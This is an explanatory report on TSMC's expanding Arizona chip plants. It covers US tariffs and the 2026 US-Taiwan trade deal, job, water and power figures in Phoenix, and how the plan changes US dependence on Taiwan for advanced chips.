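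The US government has kept open the possibility of a broader chip tariff. A review that could have ended the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. In September, Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The government had not issued that tariff by 26 November.

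Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that after the Phoenix ceremony, Trump warned that companies without American plants could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry. His only chip tariff so far is 25% with wide exemptions, so the 300% figure is a poor guide to what he will do. But a company planning a factory that will run for decades can't safely assume the exemptions will last.

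### What the courts changed

Most other Taiwanese goods face different tariffs, which have changed several times since the Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs in February 2026. Those tariffs had covered nearly all imports, at rates that varied by country. The ruling didn't affect Section 232, so the president can still use it to impose tariffs on chips.

The administration replaced the reciprocal tariffs with a temporary 10% duty on imports from all countries. When that duty expired on 24 July, a 10% duty on some Taiwanese goods took effect under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026)). The new duty followed an investigation into imports made with forced labour. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun,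 immediately warned that the rate wasn't final because a second investigation was still under way (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)).

The second investigation concerned excess manufacturing capacity. In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that practices in 14 economies, including Taiwan, burdened American commerce. It proposed a tariff of up to 15% on Taiwanese goods, with exemptions that include semiconductor products, according to *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15%* (張, 2026).

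| Period | Tariff on most non-chip goods from Taiwan | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the January 2026 deal | 20% plus the ordinary duty | Emergency powers, which the court rejected |
| February to July 2026 | 10% plus the ordinary duty | Section 122, a temporary measure |
| Since 24 July 2026 | 10%, including the ordinary duty | Section 301, forced labour |
| Proposed for 2027 | 15%, including the ordinary duty | Section 301, excess capacity |

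The temporary measure adds 10 percentage points to a product's ordinary duty, while the current 10% rate includes the ordinary duty. If the ordinary duty is 6%, the total is 16% under the temporary measure and 10% under the current one.

The public can comment on the new rate until 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January, according to 台灣好新聞's *美公布「結構性產能過剩」301條款調查結果* (2026). Cheng expects a final rate in early 2027, according to 郭's *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加* (2026). The USTR has also proposed a 25% rate that it could apply to all Taiwanese products if it is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments.

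The ruling has so far left Taiwan's traditional exporters better off than the January deal would have, since they pay a 10% tariff instead of 15%. It helped chipmakers much less. Chips and information technology products make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to its cabinet, and the threat to those exports comes mainly from Section 232.

### The January 2026 deal

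The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026 and a trade agreement in February. They don't have formal diplomatic relations, so the bodies that represent them in each other's capitals signed the January document. The government didn't release its full text that day, according to Thompson Hine's *United States and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade & Investment*. The main terms appear in a fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*:

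- **Investment:** Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in chip, energy and AI production in the United States.
- **Credit guarantees:** Taiwan will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit to help more of its companies invest there.
- **General tariff:** the reciprocal tariff on Taiwanese goods will be no more than 15%, down from 20%.
- **Other Section 232 tariffs:** duties on Taiwanese car parts and wood products will also be no more than 15%.
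- **Chips:** companies that build chip factories in the United States can import a certain quantity of chips without paying Section 232 duties.

A credit guarantee is a promise to cover a lender's losses if a borrower can't repay, so the $250 billion in guarantees may never become spending. Many reports still added it to the first $250 billion and called it a $500 billion deal. The guarantees are mainly useful to TSMC's smaller suppliers, which can't borrow as cheaply as TSMC.

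The first $250 billion may include money that TSMC had already pledged. The fact sheet describes the investments as new, but *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg) reported that the total included the $100 billion TSMC pledged in March 2025. If the July 2026 increase also counts, TSMC has pledged $200 billion of the $250 billion, and other Taiwanese companies would need to add only $50 billion.

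### How the duty-free rule would work

While a Taiwanese company is building new chip capacity in the United States, it can import chips duty-free, up to 2.5 times the capacity it plans to add. Once the project is complete, the limit falls to 1.5 times the new capacity.

Suppose TSMC builds a fab in Phoenix that will process 40,000 wafers a month, an invented figure. The amounts below are in wafers a month, or the equivalent number of chips.

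| | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Made in the new fab | 0 | 40,000 |
| Duty-free imports from Taiwan | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Total supply free of the duty | 100,000 | 100,000 |

American customers can still buy the same number of chips without duty, because the fab's output exactly replaces the lost allowance, but 40% of them now come from Arizona. If customers wanted 120,000 wafers a month, 20,000 would be over the allowance in either period. Those 20,000 would be subject to a reduced rate during construction, but the fact sheet does not provide for one after completion.

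If a wafer sells for $25,000 and the duty is 25%, importing 100,000 wafers a month duty-free under the allowance would save $7.5 billion a year, more than TSMC's entire CHIPS Act grant. But the saving depends on a broad chip tariff that doesn't yet exist.

The rule also gives companies a reason to keep building. If TSMC started a second fab of the same size when the first was complete, and the allowances for both were added together, it could import 160,000 wafers a month duty-free (60,000 for the first fab and 100,000 for the second). Once both were complete, the allowance would fall to 120,000. A company could try to exploit this by announcing more capacity than it needed or by building slowly. The higher allowance applies only during an "approved construction period", so whether this would work depends largely on how strictly the US government approves and enforces construction schedules.

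Several details could change the result. Most advanced chips enter the United States inside servers, phones and other products, and the fact sheet doesn't specify whether those chips count towards the allowance. It also doesn't define capacity, even though an N2 wafer is worth much more than an N4 wafer. Cheng said at the signing that the final chip tariff rates and quotas were still undecided, according to Focus Taiwan.

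### Taiwan's legislature has not approved the deal

Taiwan's legislature appears not to have approved the trade agreement by early December 2026. In June, scholars warned that the United States could raise tariffs if legislators rejected it, and that Section 301 sets no upper limit on the rate (the Liberty Times' *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅* (2026)).

The two governments have nevertheless begun to carry out parts of the deal. Taiwan's cabinet says the United States has gradually applied the promised Section 232 terms since May to goods such as car parts and wood products. It also says that the chip terms are in the January memorandum and that Taiwan has already secured them. If legislators rejected the trade agreement, the chip terms might therefore survive, but the US government could cite the rejection as a reason to withdraw them.

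### What caused the July increase

The U.S. Department of Commerce presented TSMC's July increase as a result of the January deal. In the same press release, Wei thanked the administration but attributed the investment to strong demand over several years from TSMC's American customers. The order of events gives some support to both explanations.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Wei tells analysts that TSMC is close to securing a second large piece of land in Arizona |
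| Early January 2026 | TSMC buys about 900 acres next to its site |
| 15 January 2026 | The United States and Taiwan sign the investment memorandum, amid reports of four more fabs |
| 1 July 2026 | Trump says TSMC is doubling its Arizona plants |
| 16 July 2026 | TSMC announces another $100 billion |

TSMC was looking for land at least three months before the deal, and Wei said in October that it wanted room to respond to demand for AI chips. This supports TSMC's account, but the deal could still have been a cause, because the two governments had been negotiating since the spring of 2025. TSMC could have wanted the land both to serve its customers and to prepare for what Washington was likely to ask.

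The January reports are better evidence for the Commerce Department. Tom's Hardware described four fabs, the same number of facilities as in the July announcement. Lutnick mentioned the land purchase in a television interview and added, "I'll let them go through with their board and give them time." On the same day he said he expected TSMC to double its presence in the United States (NTD's *US, Taiwan Reach $500 Billion Chips Deal* (2026)). Trump made a similar claim two weeks before TSMC's announcement (Revell's *Trump says Taiwan is doubling the size of chipmaking plant in Arizona* (2026)). The administration therefore very probably knew the outline of the expansion six months before TSMC made it public, and had discussed it as part of the deal.

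#### The case for tariffs

Trump and Lutnick argue that the threat of tariffs brought the investment. TSMC has pledged $200 billion of its $265 billion since Trump returned to office, and its CHIPS Act grant didn't grow with those pledges. The duty-free rule also gives the company a direct reason to build more in the United States, even though the broad chip tariff remains only a threat.

But the same administration also raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the extra ten percentage points are worth $10 billion, more than the whole grant. It is therefore misleading to credit TSMC's additional investment to tariffs alone.

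Tariff threats don't always succeed, either. Solidigm, a subsidiary of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, faced the same tariff pressure as other foreign chipmakers but dropped a plan for two plants in New York worth about $45 billion, as Lee reported. Sales from SK Hynix's factory in China were supposed to help pay for the plants, but SK Hynix struggled to get American permission to send more chipmaking equipment there, and the finances no longer worked. TSMC doesn't have this problem because it can pay for its plants from its own earnings.

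#### The case for the CHIPS Act

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, said in December that she was glad the current administration had built on the CHIPS Act instead of repealing it, according to 黃. Supporters of this view can point to the first three fabs. In January 2024, TSMC delayed the second fab, partly because it didn't know how much federal support it would get. Three months later, when it agreed to preliminary terms for its grant, it increased its plan by $25 billion.

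The early fabs also make the later ones easier to build. TSMC now has trained workers, nearby suppliers and a working factory in Phoenix. Without them, it would have found it much harder to pledge another $200 billion. A 2026 working paper by Bilge Erten and colleagues, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that American chip companies started hiring in expectation of subsidies as early as June 2021, a year before the act passed. The act may therefore have influenced companies before the government had paid any of them.

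TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, during Trump's first term and more than two years before the CHIPS Act became law. It made clear that it expected government support, but it didn't yet have a grant. The act is a good explanation for TSMC's expansion from one fab to three, but a weaker one for the growth from eight facilities to 12.

#### The case for demand

TSMC says it is investing because its customers need the chips. It can't fill its current orders, and it moved up the second fab's opening because of AI demand, without any increase in its grant. Demand also best explains why it is building so much everywhere. It has 13 fabs and packaging plants under construction in Taiwan, where neither American subsidies nor the duty-free rule gives it a reason to build.

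Demand for chips alone doesn't explain why TSMC chose Arizona, since it could have built the four additional facilities in Taiwan. Some American customers do want local production, but partly because they fear tariffs.

Arizona's expected share of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below is a rough test of whether demand or government policy is driving the expansion there. The share was about 30% when the plan had six fabs. If it is still 30% with the July additions, TSMC must be expanding in Taiwan at about the same rate, which would suggest that demand is driving both. If the share has risen, government policy is more likely to have moved production to Arizona. The City of Phoenix gives 30%, but that may be the older figure, so the test is inconclusive for now.

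Most likely, demand determined how much new capacity TSMC needed, and American policy led TSMC to build more of it in Arizona and to announce a large total in 2026. Tariffs would probably have produced a much smaller increase without the AI boom, because TSMC loses money on fabs it can't fill. If there had been no tariff threat or tax credit, TSMC would probably still have expanded in Phoenix, but more slowly and with fewer plants.

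The lack of a timetable also suits both sides, because the administration immediately gets the large pledge it wants and TSMC can decide how quickly to build as orders arrive. If the broad chip tariff takes effect and the duty-free allowance depends on approved construction schedules, TSMC will have much less freedom to delay.

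## Workers, water and power in Phoenix

TSMC expects more than 18,000 people to work at the Phoenix site once all 12 planned facilities are open. In July 2026 it employed just over 3,500 people in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix. The job numbers in speeches and headlines are much larger, mostly because they also count construction workers and jobs at other companies.

### What the job figures count

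| Source | Construction | Permanent jobs at TSMC | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act award, 2024 (three fabs) | Over 20,000 | Over 6,000 | Tens of thousands |
| White House, November 2026 | Not given separately | Not given separately | Over 10,000 direct and 11,000 indirect |
| TSMC, December 2026 | Over 40,000 | Over 18,000 | Over 20,000 indirect |
| White House, December 2026 | 43,000 | 18,000 technicians and engineers | About 39,000 unexplained |

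TSMC's three December figures, which Evertiq reported, add up to about 78,000 jobs. The White House projects more than 100,000 and calls all of them direct, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Breaks Ground on TSMC Arizona Expansion Tied to $365 Billion Plan* (2026). The builders, technicians and engineers in that projection total only 61,000. Adding all of TSMC's indirect jobs, which are those at suppliers and other businesses that depend on the project, would still leave the total about 19,000 short of 100,000.

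Trump gave an even higher number, 111,000 jobs. He may have added the 100,000 direct jobs to the 11,000 indirect ones from the White House's November estimate, which appears in EconoTimes' *Trump Is Scheduled to Attend TSMC Arizona Groundbreaking* (2026). The White House has not explained the figure.

The construction job numbers count everyone who works on the project over many years. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that handles the CHIPS Act awards, described the 20,000 in the 2024 award as "unique accumulated" jobs. Fewer people are on the site at any one time. Cirrone put the number of construction workers in late November at 12,000 to 15,000, and TSMC counted about 12,000 in 2023.

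TSMC also promised 40,000 construction jobs in March 2025, when it planned eight fabs and packaging plants. The number did not change when it added four facilities in July 2026. The December figure therefore very probably counts the same jobs, perhaps spread over more years, and adding the two together would count them twice.

The figure of 18,000 permanent jobs is more plausible. It works out to 1,500 per facility, compared with 2,000 per fab in the 2024 plan. Packaging plants and shared support staff could explain the difference. Reuters reported that Wei described these as new jobs, but TSMC's announcement refers to 18,000 on-site employees, which would include the people who already work there.

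TSMC would invest $265 billion for 18,000 permanent jobs, or almost $15 million per job.

### Where the skilled staff come from

TSMC had about 2,200 employees in Arizona in mid-2024, so it has added roughly 650 a year since. To reach 18,000 by 2037, around when the pledge might be fully spent, it would have to add nearly 1,400 a year. It would also have to replace people who leave, while competing with Intel for the same workers in Phoenix.

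The technicians who maintain the machines don't need a college degree. TSMC offers them free training and runs apprenticeships with local colleges. The federal award set aside $65 million for training, according to NIST, or about $11,000 for each of the 6,000 manufacturing jobs in the 2024 plan. The state runs its own training centres, called Future48.

Newcomers to the state could also help, though most have never worked in a fab. Around 100,000 people move to Arizona each year, according to local estimates reported by Lee (2026) in *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west*.

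Experienced process engineers are harder to find, because the United States had no fab making chips this advanced for outside customers before TSMC arrived. TSMC sent about 600 of its early American recruits to Taiwan, many for a year or more, to learn on working production lines. It also brought Taiwanese engineers to Phoenix, and in mid-2024 they made up about half of its workforce there. These transfers usually depend on temporary visas for a company's own specialists, so a change in American visa policy could slow the opening of a new fab.

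TSMC expects the Taiwanese share of the workforce to fall as it hires locally. But each new fab needs people who have already run its process node, and for N2, A16 and A14 nearly all of them will be in Taiwan. The company will probably keep sending engineers as long as it keeps opening fabs.

### Disputes with workers

In 2023, TSMC blamed the delay at the first fab on a shortage of workers who could install its equipment, and it sought visas for about 500 more people from Taiwan. Arizona construction unions objected, arguing that American workers could do the job and that TSMC was using the delay as an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. One union petitioned Congress to block the visas. TSMC replied that the Taiwanese specialists would stay only temporarily and wouldn't replace anyone on the site.

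The unions had also complained about safety and poor communication. In December 2023, TSMC and the state's building trades council agreed to work together on training and safety and to consult regularly. TSMC committed to favour local hiring but could still bring in foreign specialists. The agreement ended the public fight over visas, but some concern about safety remained. In May 2024, a truck driver who was collecting waste sulfuric acid from the site died after an explosion.

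Deborah Howington, who worked in recruitment for TSMC in the United States, sued the company for discrimination in a federal court in California in August 2024. She alleged that it favoured Taiwanese and other East Asian staff in hiring and promotion, and that managers held business discussions in Mandarin, which excluded other employees. By mid-2025, more than two dozen current and former workers had joined the case, some of them alleging harassment and unsafe conditions.

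TSMC said that it hires and promotes people without regard to race or nationality and that employees have ways to raise concerns. The case was still pending in mid-2025, and the court had not ruled on whether the allegations were true.

The large number of Taiwanese staff doesn't prove discrimination, because a company opening its first advanced American fab would need many of its own engineers whatever its attitude to local workers. The plaintiffs also allege discrimination in promotions and daily treatment, which a shortage of experienced engineers wouldn't excuse.

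### How a fab uses water

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, many of which leave particles or chemicals on the wafer. Machines rinse these off with ultrapure water, which has had almost all its minerals and other impurities removed. Tap water would leave residues large enough to ruin the circuits. Phoenix's tap water is high in calcium and magnesium, so it needs extra treatment.

One wafer can take 2,200 to 3,000 gallons of ultrapure water, according to an industry estimate cited by Real Estate Daily News. At the first fab's planned output of 20,000 wafers a month, that comes to 1.5 million to 2 million gallons a day. TSMC says the fab uses about 4.75 million gallons a day in total, according to Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* (2025). The rest goes to uses such as cooling towers and scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of exhaust air, although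 advanced chips may also need more rinsing than the estimate assumes.

TSMC recycles about 65% of the first fab's water. Its present system cleans wastewater well enough for the cooling towers and scrubbers but not for rinsing wafers, according to In Business Phoenix's *TSMC Breaks Ground on ‘Near-Zero’ Discharge Water Plant to Back Fabs*. The new recycling plant, due in 2028, will turn wastewater back into ultrapure water. It will serve the first two fabs, and TSMC can expand it for later ones. The company expects to recycle 85% at first and 90% or more later.

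The table shows how much new water the site would need at each rate, in millions of gallons a day. The last row assumes that nine of the 12 facilities are fabs and that each uses as much as the average of the first three. It leaves out the packaging plants.

| | Total use | New water at 65% recycling | At 85% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4.75 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| First three fabs | 16.4 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
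| Nine fabs | 49 | 17 | 7 | 5 |

Demand will probably be higher than the figures in the last two columns. The total for three fabs comes from a 2024 newspaper report, cited by Axios, which also said the city would supply 4.2 million gallons a day, about 26% of what the fabs use. The recycling rate may apply only to wastewater, and TSMC can't recover water that evaporates from the cooling towers. At that 26% share, nine fabs would need about 13 million gallons a day from the city. Real Estate Daily News gives a slightly higher total for the first three fabs, 17.2 million gallons a day, which makes little difference.

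### The city's supply and the Colorado River

Phoenix supplies its customers with roughly 270 million gallons of water a day. The first three fabs would use 4.2 million gallons of that, or about 1.6%, and nine fabs would use 13 million, or about 5%. Without recycling, nine fabs would need 18%, so keeping the share near 5% depends on TSMC expanding the recycling plant as it adds fabs.

Phoenix gets about 40% of its water from the Colorado River, 58% from the Salt and Verde rivers and 2% from groundwater, according to the city's *Phoenix Calls for New Federal Funds, Basin-Wide Action Following Colorado River Decision*. The Colorado's two largest reservoirs are at record lows. In August 2026, the federal government cut Arizona's share of the river by 760,000 acre-feet a year for 2027 and 2028. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, according to Axios' *Feds announce Colorado River cuts for Arizona*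 (2026).

The cut is 27% of Arizona's Colorado River supply and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to NPR's *Arizona's taps won't run dry, but water bills will go up*. Phoenix was still working out its own share in August. The nearby town of Gilbert expects to lose 20% of its Colorado River water. If Phoenix lost 20% to 27% of its Colorado River water, it would have 21 million to 29 million fewer gallons a day, a loss of 8% to 11% of its total supply.

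That is more than nine fabs would need even at today's recycling rate, so the cuts to river water are a much bigger problem for Phoenix than TSMC's water use. But the second fab is due to open in the third quarter of 2027, during the first year of the cuts and before the recycling plant is ready. If it uses as much water as the first three fabs do on average and recycles 65% of it, it would need almost 2 million gallons of new water a day.

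Phoenix says it can keep supplying homes and businesses without mandatory restrictions. It has stored water underground, and in 2023 it finished a $300 million pipeline that carries water from the Salt and Verde rivers to the north of the city, where TSMC's site is. Before that, north Phoenix depended largely on the Colorado River. The city is also building a plant to turn sewage into drinking water, which could open in early 2029 and cost more than $359 million.

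The water supply after 2028 is less certain. NPR reports that the federal government can cut water to Arizona, California and Nevada by up to 40% as early as 2028. The agency that manages much of the stored water has agreed to replace all of the cities' losses, but only for a year. TSMC's fabs are unlikely to run short, because Phoenix has several water sources and strong economic reasons to keep the fabs open. Higher water bills for everyone are more likely, and the city's water adviser expects them.

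### Electricity

A fab uses a lot of electricity because its machines, pumps and air filters run day and night. Before TSMC added the four facilities in July, public estimates put demand at about 200 megawatts for the first fab and about 1,200 megawatts for the whole site. The company has not published a power estimate for the $265 billion plan. Nine fabs that each used as much as the first would need 1,800 megawatts, and actual demand could be higher because newer nodes rely more on lithography machines that use a lot of power.

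Arizona Public Service (APS), the utility that supplies the site, had a record peak demand of about 8,600 megawatts in August 2025. The first fab's demand equals about 2% of that peak, and the demand of nine fabs would equal about 21%. Data centres are growing in the same area. Even before TSMC's latest expansions, APS expected its peak demand to pass 13,000 megawatts by 2038.

APS plans to meet much of the growth with natural gas. It is adding about 400 megawatts of capacity at its Redhawk power station, due in 2028. It has also proposed a gas plant of up to 2,000 megawatts near Gila Bend, southwest of Phoenix, where the first units would start running around 2030. It has committed to buying gas from a new pipeline and plans to add more solar power and batteries. Nine fabs could use almost as much power as the Gila Bend plant could produce, but most of them won't open until the 2030s, which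 gives APS time to build.

The main risk for other customers is having to pay for power stations that large users asked for. APS says that its biggest new customers should cover the cost of serving them, but state regulators decide how to divide that cost among customers. If TSMC delayed several fabs after APS had built power stations for them, APS would have to find other buyers for the electricity or try to recover the money from its other customers.

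### State and city support

Phoenix agreed in 2020 to spend about $205 million on roads, water pipes and sewers for TSMC's site. Most of this infrastructure can also serve new homes and businesses in the area. The state has helped with training and recruitment. Governor Katie Hobbs and Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego welcomed the July expansion.

The Greater Phoenix Economic Council estimated in 2024 that the first three fabs would bring Arizona $1.4 billion in tax revenue over 13 years, or a little over $100 million a year, according to TSMC's website. The full amount would quickly repay the city's spending, but part of it goes to the state and other local governments. The council works to attract companies to the region, so it has an interest in a high estimate.

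### Why TSMC has met little local opposition

Some of the sharpest disputes over development in Arizona concern data centres. Residents near Tucson have campaigned against Project Blue, a 600-megawatt data centre, with a slogan that amounts to "not one drop for data", according to 凤凰网's *耗水大户台积电没人骂，用水更少的AI数据中心为何惹毛美国人？* (2026), which draws on an article in The Verge. The developer now plans to pump 31 million gallons of groundwater a year. TSMC's first fab needs about 600 million gallons of new water a year, roughly 20 times as much.

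Project Blue would have only about 200 permanent jobs, though, while TSMC already employs more than 3,500 people. The data centre's developer also signed a confidentiality agreement with the local government and later replaced a planned pipeline for recycled water with groundwater pumping, so residents had reasons besides the amount of water to distrust the project. Farms use about 70% of the state's water but draw less anger than either project.

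Residents of Peoria objected to the traffic, water use and height of Amkor's chip packaging plant, and in 2025 the city moved it to a larger site farther from their homes.

Others doubt that Phoenix is a sensible place for fabs. Josh Lepawsky, a geographer who studies the electronics industry, told Fortune (2024) that a fab runs for 10 to 30 years, long enough for the climate to change, and that its owner can't move it if water runs short. Danny Seiden, the head of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce and Industry, had argued that conservation would let the state meet demand for water, and pointed to an Intel site in nearby Chandler that treats more than 9 million gallons of water a day for reuse.

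Intel's experience shows that water recycling works at the scale TSMC needs, at least for its first few fabs. Lepawsky's concern still partly holds, because even a fab that recycles 90% of its water needs a dependable source for the rest, and the federal government has set the Colorado River cuts only through 2028.

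## What the plan changes for Taiwan and for US dependence on it

The Phoenix site is partly meant to make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, where a blockade or a war could stop most of the world's advanced chip production. That dependence will fall very little before 2029, but it will fall a good deal by the late 2030s if TSMC builds everything it has pledged.

### Taiwan's share today

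Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometers in 2022, South Korea had 31% and the United States had 0%. Politicians often say that Taiwan makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, but that number goes back to the same two organisations' estimate for 2019, which gave Taiwan 92% and South Korea the rest.

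"Below 10 nanometers" covers several generations of technology, and Taiwan's position is stronger in the newest ones. TSMC makes all of its N2 chips in Taiwan and will make nearly all of its N3 chips there until its second Phoenix fab opens in 2027. Samsung makes comparable chips in South Korea but has far fewer outside customers. Intel began producing chips on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025, so far mostly for its own products.

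For AI processors, the United States depends on a single company, TSMC, as well as on Taiwan. According to 张, Wei said in October that everyone in AI was working with TSMC. The main exceptions are Chinese companies such as Huawei, which rely on Chinese fabs because of American export controls.

Phoenix already makes some of these processors, but it can't make many. If Apple takes 70% of the first fab's planned 20,000 wafers a month, about 6,000 are left for other customers. Even if Nvidia got all of them, they would yield roughly 84,000 to 150,000 Blackwell processors a month. At the end of 2025, TSMC's packaging lines could have handled about 1.2 million processors of that size a month. Phoenix's share was therefore at most 7 to 12%, and probably much less, since AMD also uses the fab. Packaging capacity has grown since then, so Taiwan very likely still makes more than 90% of TSMC's AI processor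 wafers. It also packages almost all of the processors.

### Arizona's share when the plan is complete

TSMC forecasts that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond will be in Arizona once the site is complete. Jeff Su, its head of investor relations, repeated the figure in January, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). An analyst had asked when the company would reach that share, and Wei answered that TSMC was speeding up in Arizona but gave no date. He added that most of the new capacity was in Taiwan.

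The 30% is a share of TSMC's output, not the world's. To convert it, one has to assume how much of the world's capacity at these nodes TSMC will have:

| TSMC's share of world capacity | Arizona fabs' world share | TSMC in Taiwan | Samsung, Intel and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 49% | 30% |
| 80% | 24% | 56% | 20% |
| 90% | 27% | 63% | 10% |

The American total would be higher than the second column, because Intel and Samsung also have advanced fabs in the United States.

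These results are close to two independent forecasts, although the forecasts count older nodes too and cover all companies:

| Forecast | Chips counted | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and trade group, 2024 | Logic below 10 nanometers | 69% in 2022, 47% in 2032 | 0% in 2022, 28% in 2032 |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | Foundry chips at 16 nanometers and below | 71% in 2021, 58% in 2030 | 22% in 2030 |

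Neither forecast includes the July 2026 increase. The older one also assumed Intel would build faster than it has, and Intel has since delayed its large Ohio site to the early 2030s. Still, in both forecasts Taiwan is the largest producer by a wide margin at the end of the period.

The July increase may raise TSMC's 30% figure to as much as 43%, by a rough calculation. Four of the six Phoenix fabs in the earlier plan were to run 2-nanometer or newer technology. If those four made up 30% of TSMC's capacity at these nodes, two or three more fabs of the same size would raise the share to about 39% or 43%, provided TSMC added nothing to its plans in Taiwan. TSMC has been adding to those plans, so the real figure should be between 30% and 43%.

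### Why the share can stay modest while output grows

TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. On its July call, the company said it was building 13 plants there. That number includes packaging plants, as Arizona's 12 does, although some reports described all 13 as wafer fabs. By October TSMC had almost 20 plants under construction worldwide, according to the call transcript in 张's article. The article's summary gives nearly 25 projects, but the transcript is the better source and matches Wei's count of 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

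The Taiwanese programme covers every recent generation:

- **N3:** one new fab in Tainan is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027. In October TSMC added another there, for the first half of 2028.
- **N2:** TSMC is adding capacity at several fabs in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung.
- **A14:** the company originally planned four fabs in Taichung and intended to use two of them for A14. All four may now run it, TrendForce reported, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News. The same report put the investment at about $49 billion.
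- **Packaging:** TSMC is to build three more plants in Chiayi, according to a July headline from Focus Taiwan.

An analyst on the July call cited a TSMC projection that capacity for the 2-nanometer family would grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, which would almost triple it in two years. Wei replied that the number was now bigger. The third Phoenix fab, the first there to make 2-nanometer chips, isn't due until the end of the decade, so unless it opens early, all of that growth will be in Taiwan.

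The table shows how much capacity Arizona would then have to build to reach 30%. It uses a scale on which TSMC's 2026 capacity for chips at 2 nanometers and beyond, all of it in Taiwan, equals 100.

| Capacity in Taiwan | Arizona capacity needed for 30% |
|---|---|
| 290 (about the 2028 level) | 124 |
| 400 | 171 |
| 580 (double the 2028 level) | 249 |

Even if TSMC stopped expanding in Taiwan after 2028, Arizona would need more 2-nanometer capacity than the whole company had in 2026. If Taiwan's capacity doubled again, Arizona would have to build twice as much to keep the same share.

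TSMC has reasons besides American policy to spread out its fabs. When asked in January whether data centres would have enough power, Wei said he worried first about electricity in Taiwan, because he needed enough to keep expanding. Taiwan imports more than 90% of its energy and closed its last operating nuclear reactor in 2025. If power or land limits construction there, Arizona's share could rise faster than TSMC now plans.

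### American targets and Taiwan's answer

US officials have set several targets for domestic production, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Official | Target |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gina Raimondo | About 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030 |
| September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | A "50-50" split with Taiwan, and 40% domestic production by the end of Trump's term |
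| January 2026 | Howard Lutnick | 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain moved to the United States |
| July 2026 | Donald Trump | 50% of the global chip market, or 40 to 60% of chip manufacturing, by the end of his term |

*Terafab and DRAM reveal Tan's long-term vision for Intel* (Liang, 2026) gave Trump's goal as half of the global chip market, while the range of 40 to 60% comes from an interview covered in the Central News Agency's *川普再提台灣 稱卸任前40%至60%晶片製造落腳美國* (2026). In that interview, Trump repeated his claim that Taiwan had taken the entire chip industry. An American scholar rejected the claim a few days later and described Taiwan and the United States as strategic partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026).

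Trump's target of 50% is out of reach for manufacturing by the time his term ends in January 2029. Phoenix should then have two TSMC fabs running, with a planned capacity of about 50,000 wafers a month, less than 4% of what TSMC could produce worldwide in 2024. The United States had about 10% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022, and Boston Consulting Group and the trade group forecast in 2024 that its share would reach 14% by 2032. American companies have for years accounted for about half of the world's chip sales, but some of them, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, own no fabs.

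Raimondo's target was more realistic because it covered only the most advanced chips and counted Intel and Samsung too. Meeting it now depends mainly on how soon the third Phoenix fab opens and how many chips Intel sells.

Taiwan's government has rejected the larger numbers. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in October 2025 that Taiwan had never agreed to a 50-50 split. In February 2026, a few weeks after the investment deal, she said she had told Washington that moving 40% of the supply chain was impossible, because Taiwan had built its network of suppliers over decades.

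Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, responded to Trump's July claims by saying that the United States would never have as many plants as Taiwan. He said TSMC had announced that it was building or planning 16 fabs and CoWoS packaging plants there (TechNews, *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到*, 2026).

When Kung made his comparison on 2 July, TSMC's Arizona plan included eight fabs and packaging plants, half as many as the 16 he counted for Taiwan. Two weeks later the Arizona plan included 12, so the number of future plants is now weaker evidence for his conclusion. The conclusion still holds for production, because the 16 plants add to the fabs TSMC already runs in Taiwan, whereas it had none in Phoenix when it began building there.

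### Which technology may leave Taiwan

Taiwan also limits how advanced TSMC's foreign fabs can be. Officials use N for the newest generation in Taiwan, so an "N-1" rule requires a fab abroad to be at least one generation behind, and an "N-2" rule at least two.

The government's power comes from its control over large investments abroad. In April 2025, the legislature amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let the economy ministry refuse investments that would harm national security or the economy. Premier Cho Jung-tai spoke of an N-1 rule at the time, but by the end of 2025 officials were describing the stricter N-2. The ministry can apply the rule each time TSMC asks to send more capital to its Arizona subsidiary.

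How strict N-2 is depends on what counts as a generation. A16 could count as its own generation or, as TSMC treats it, as part of the N2 family.

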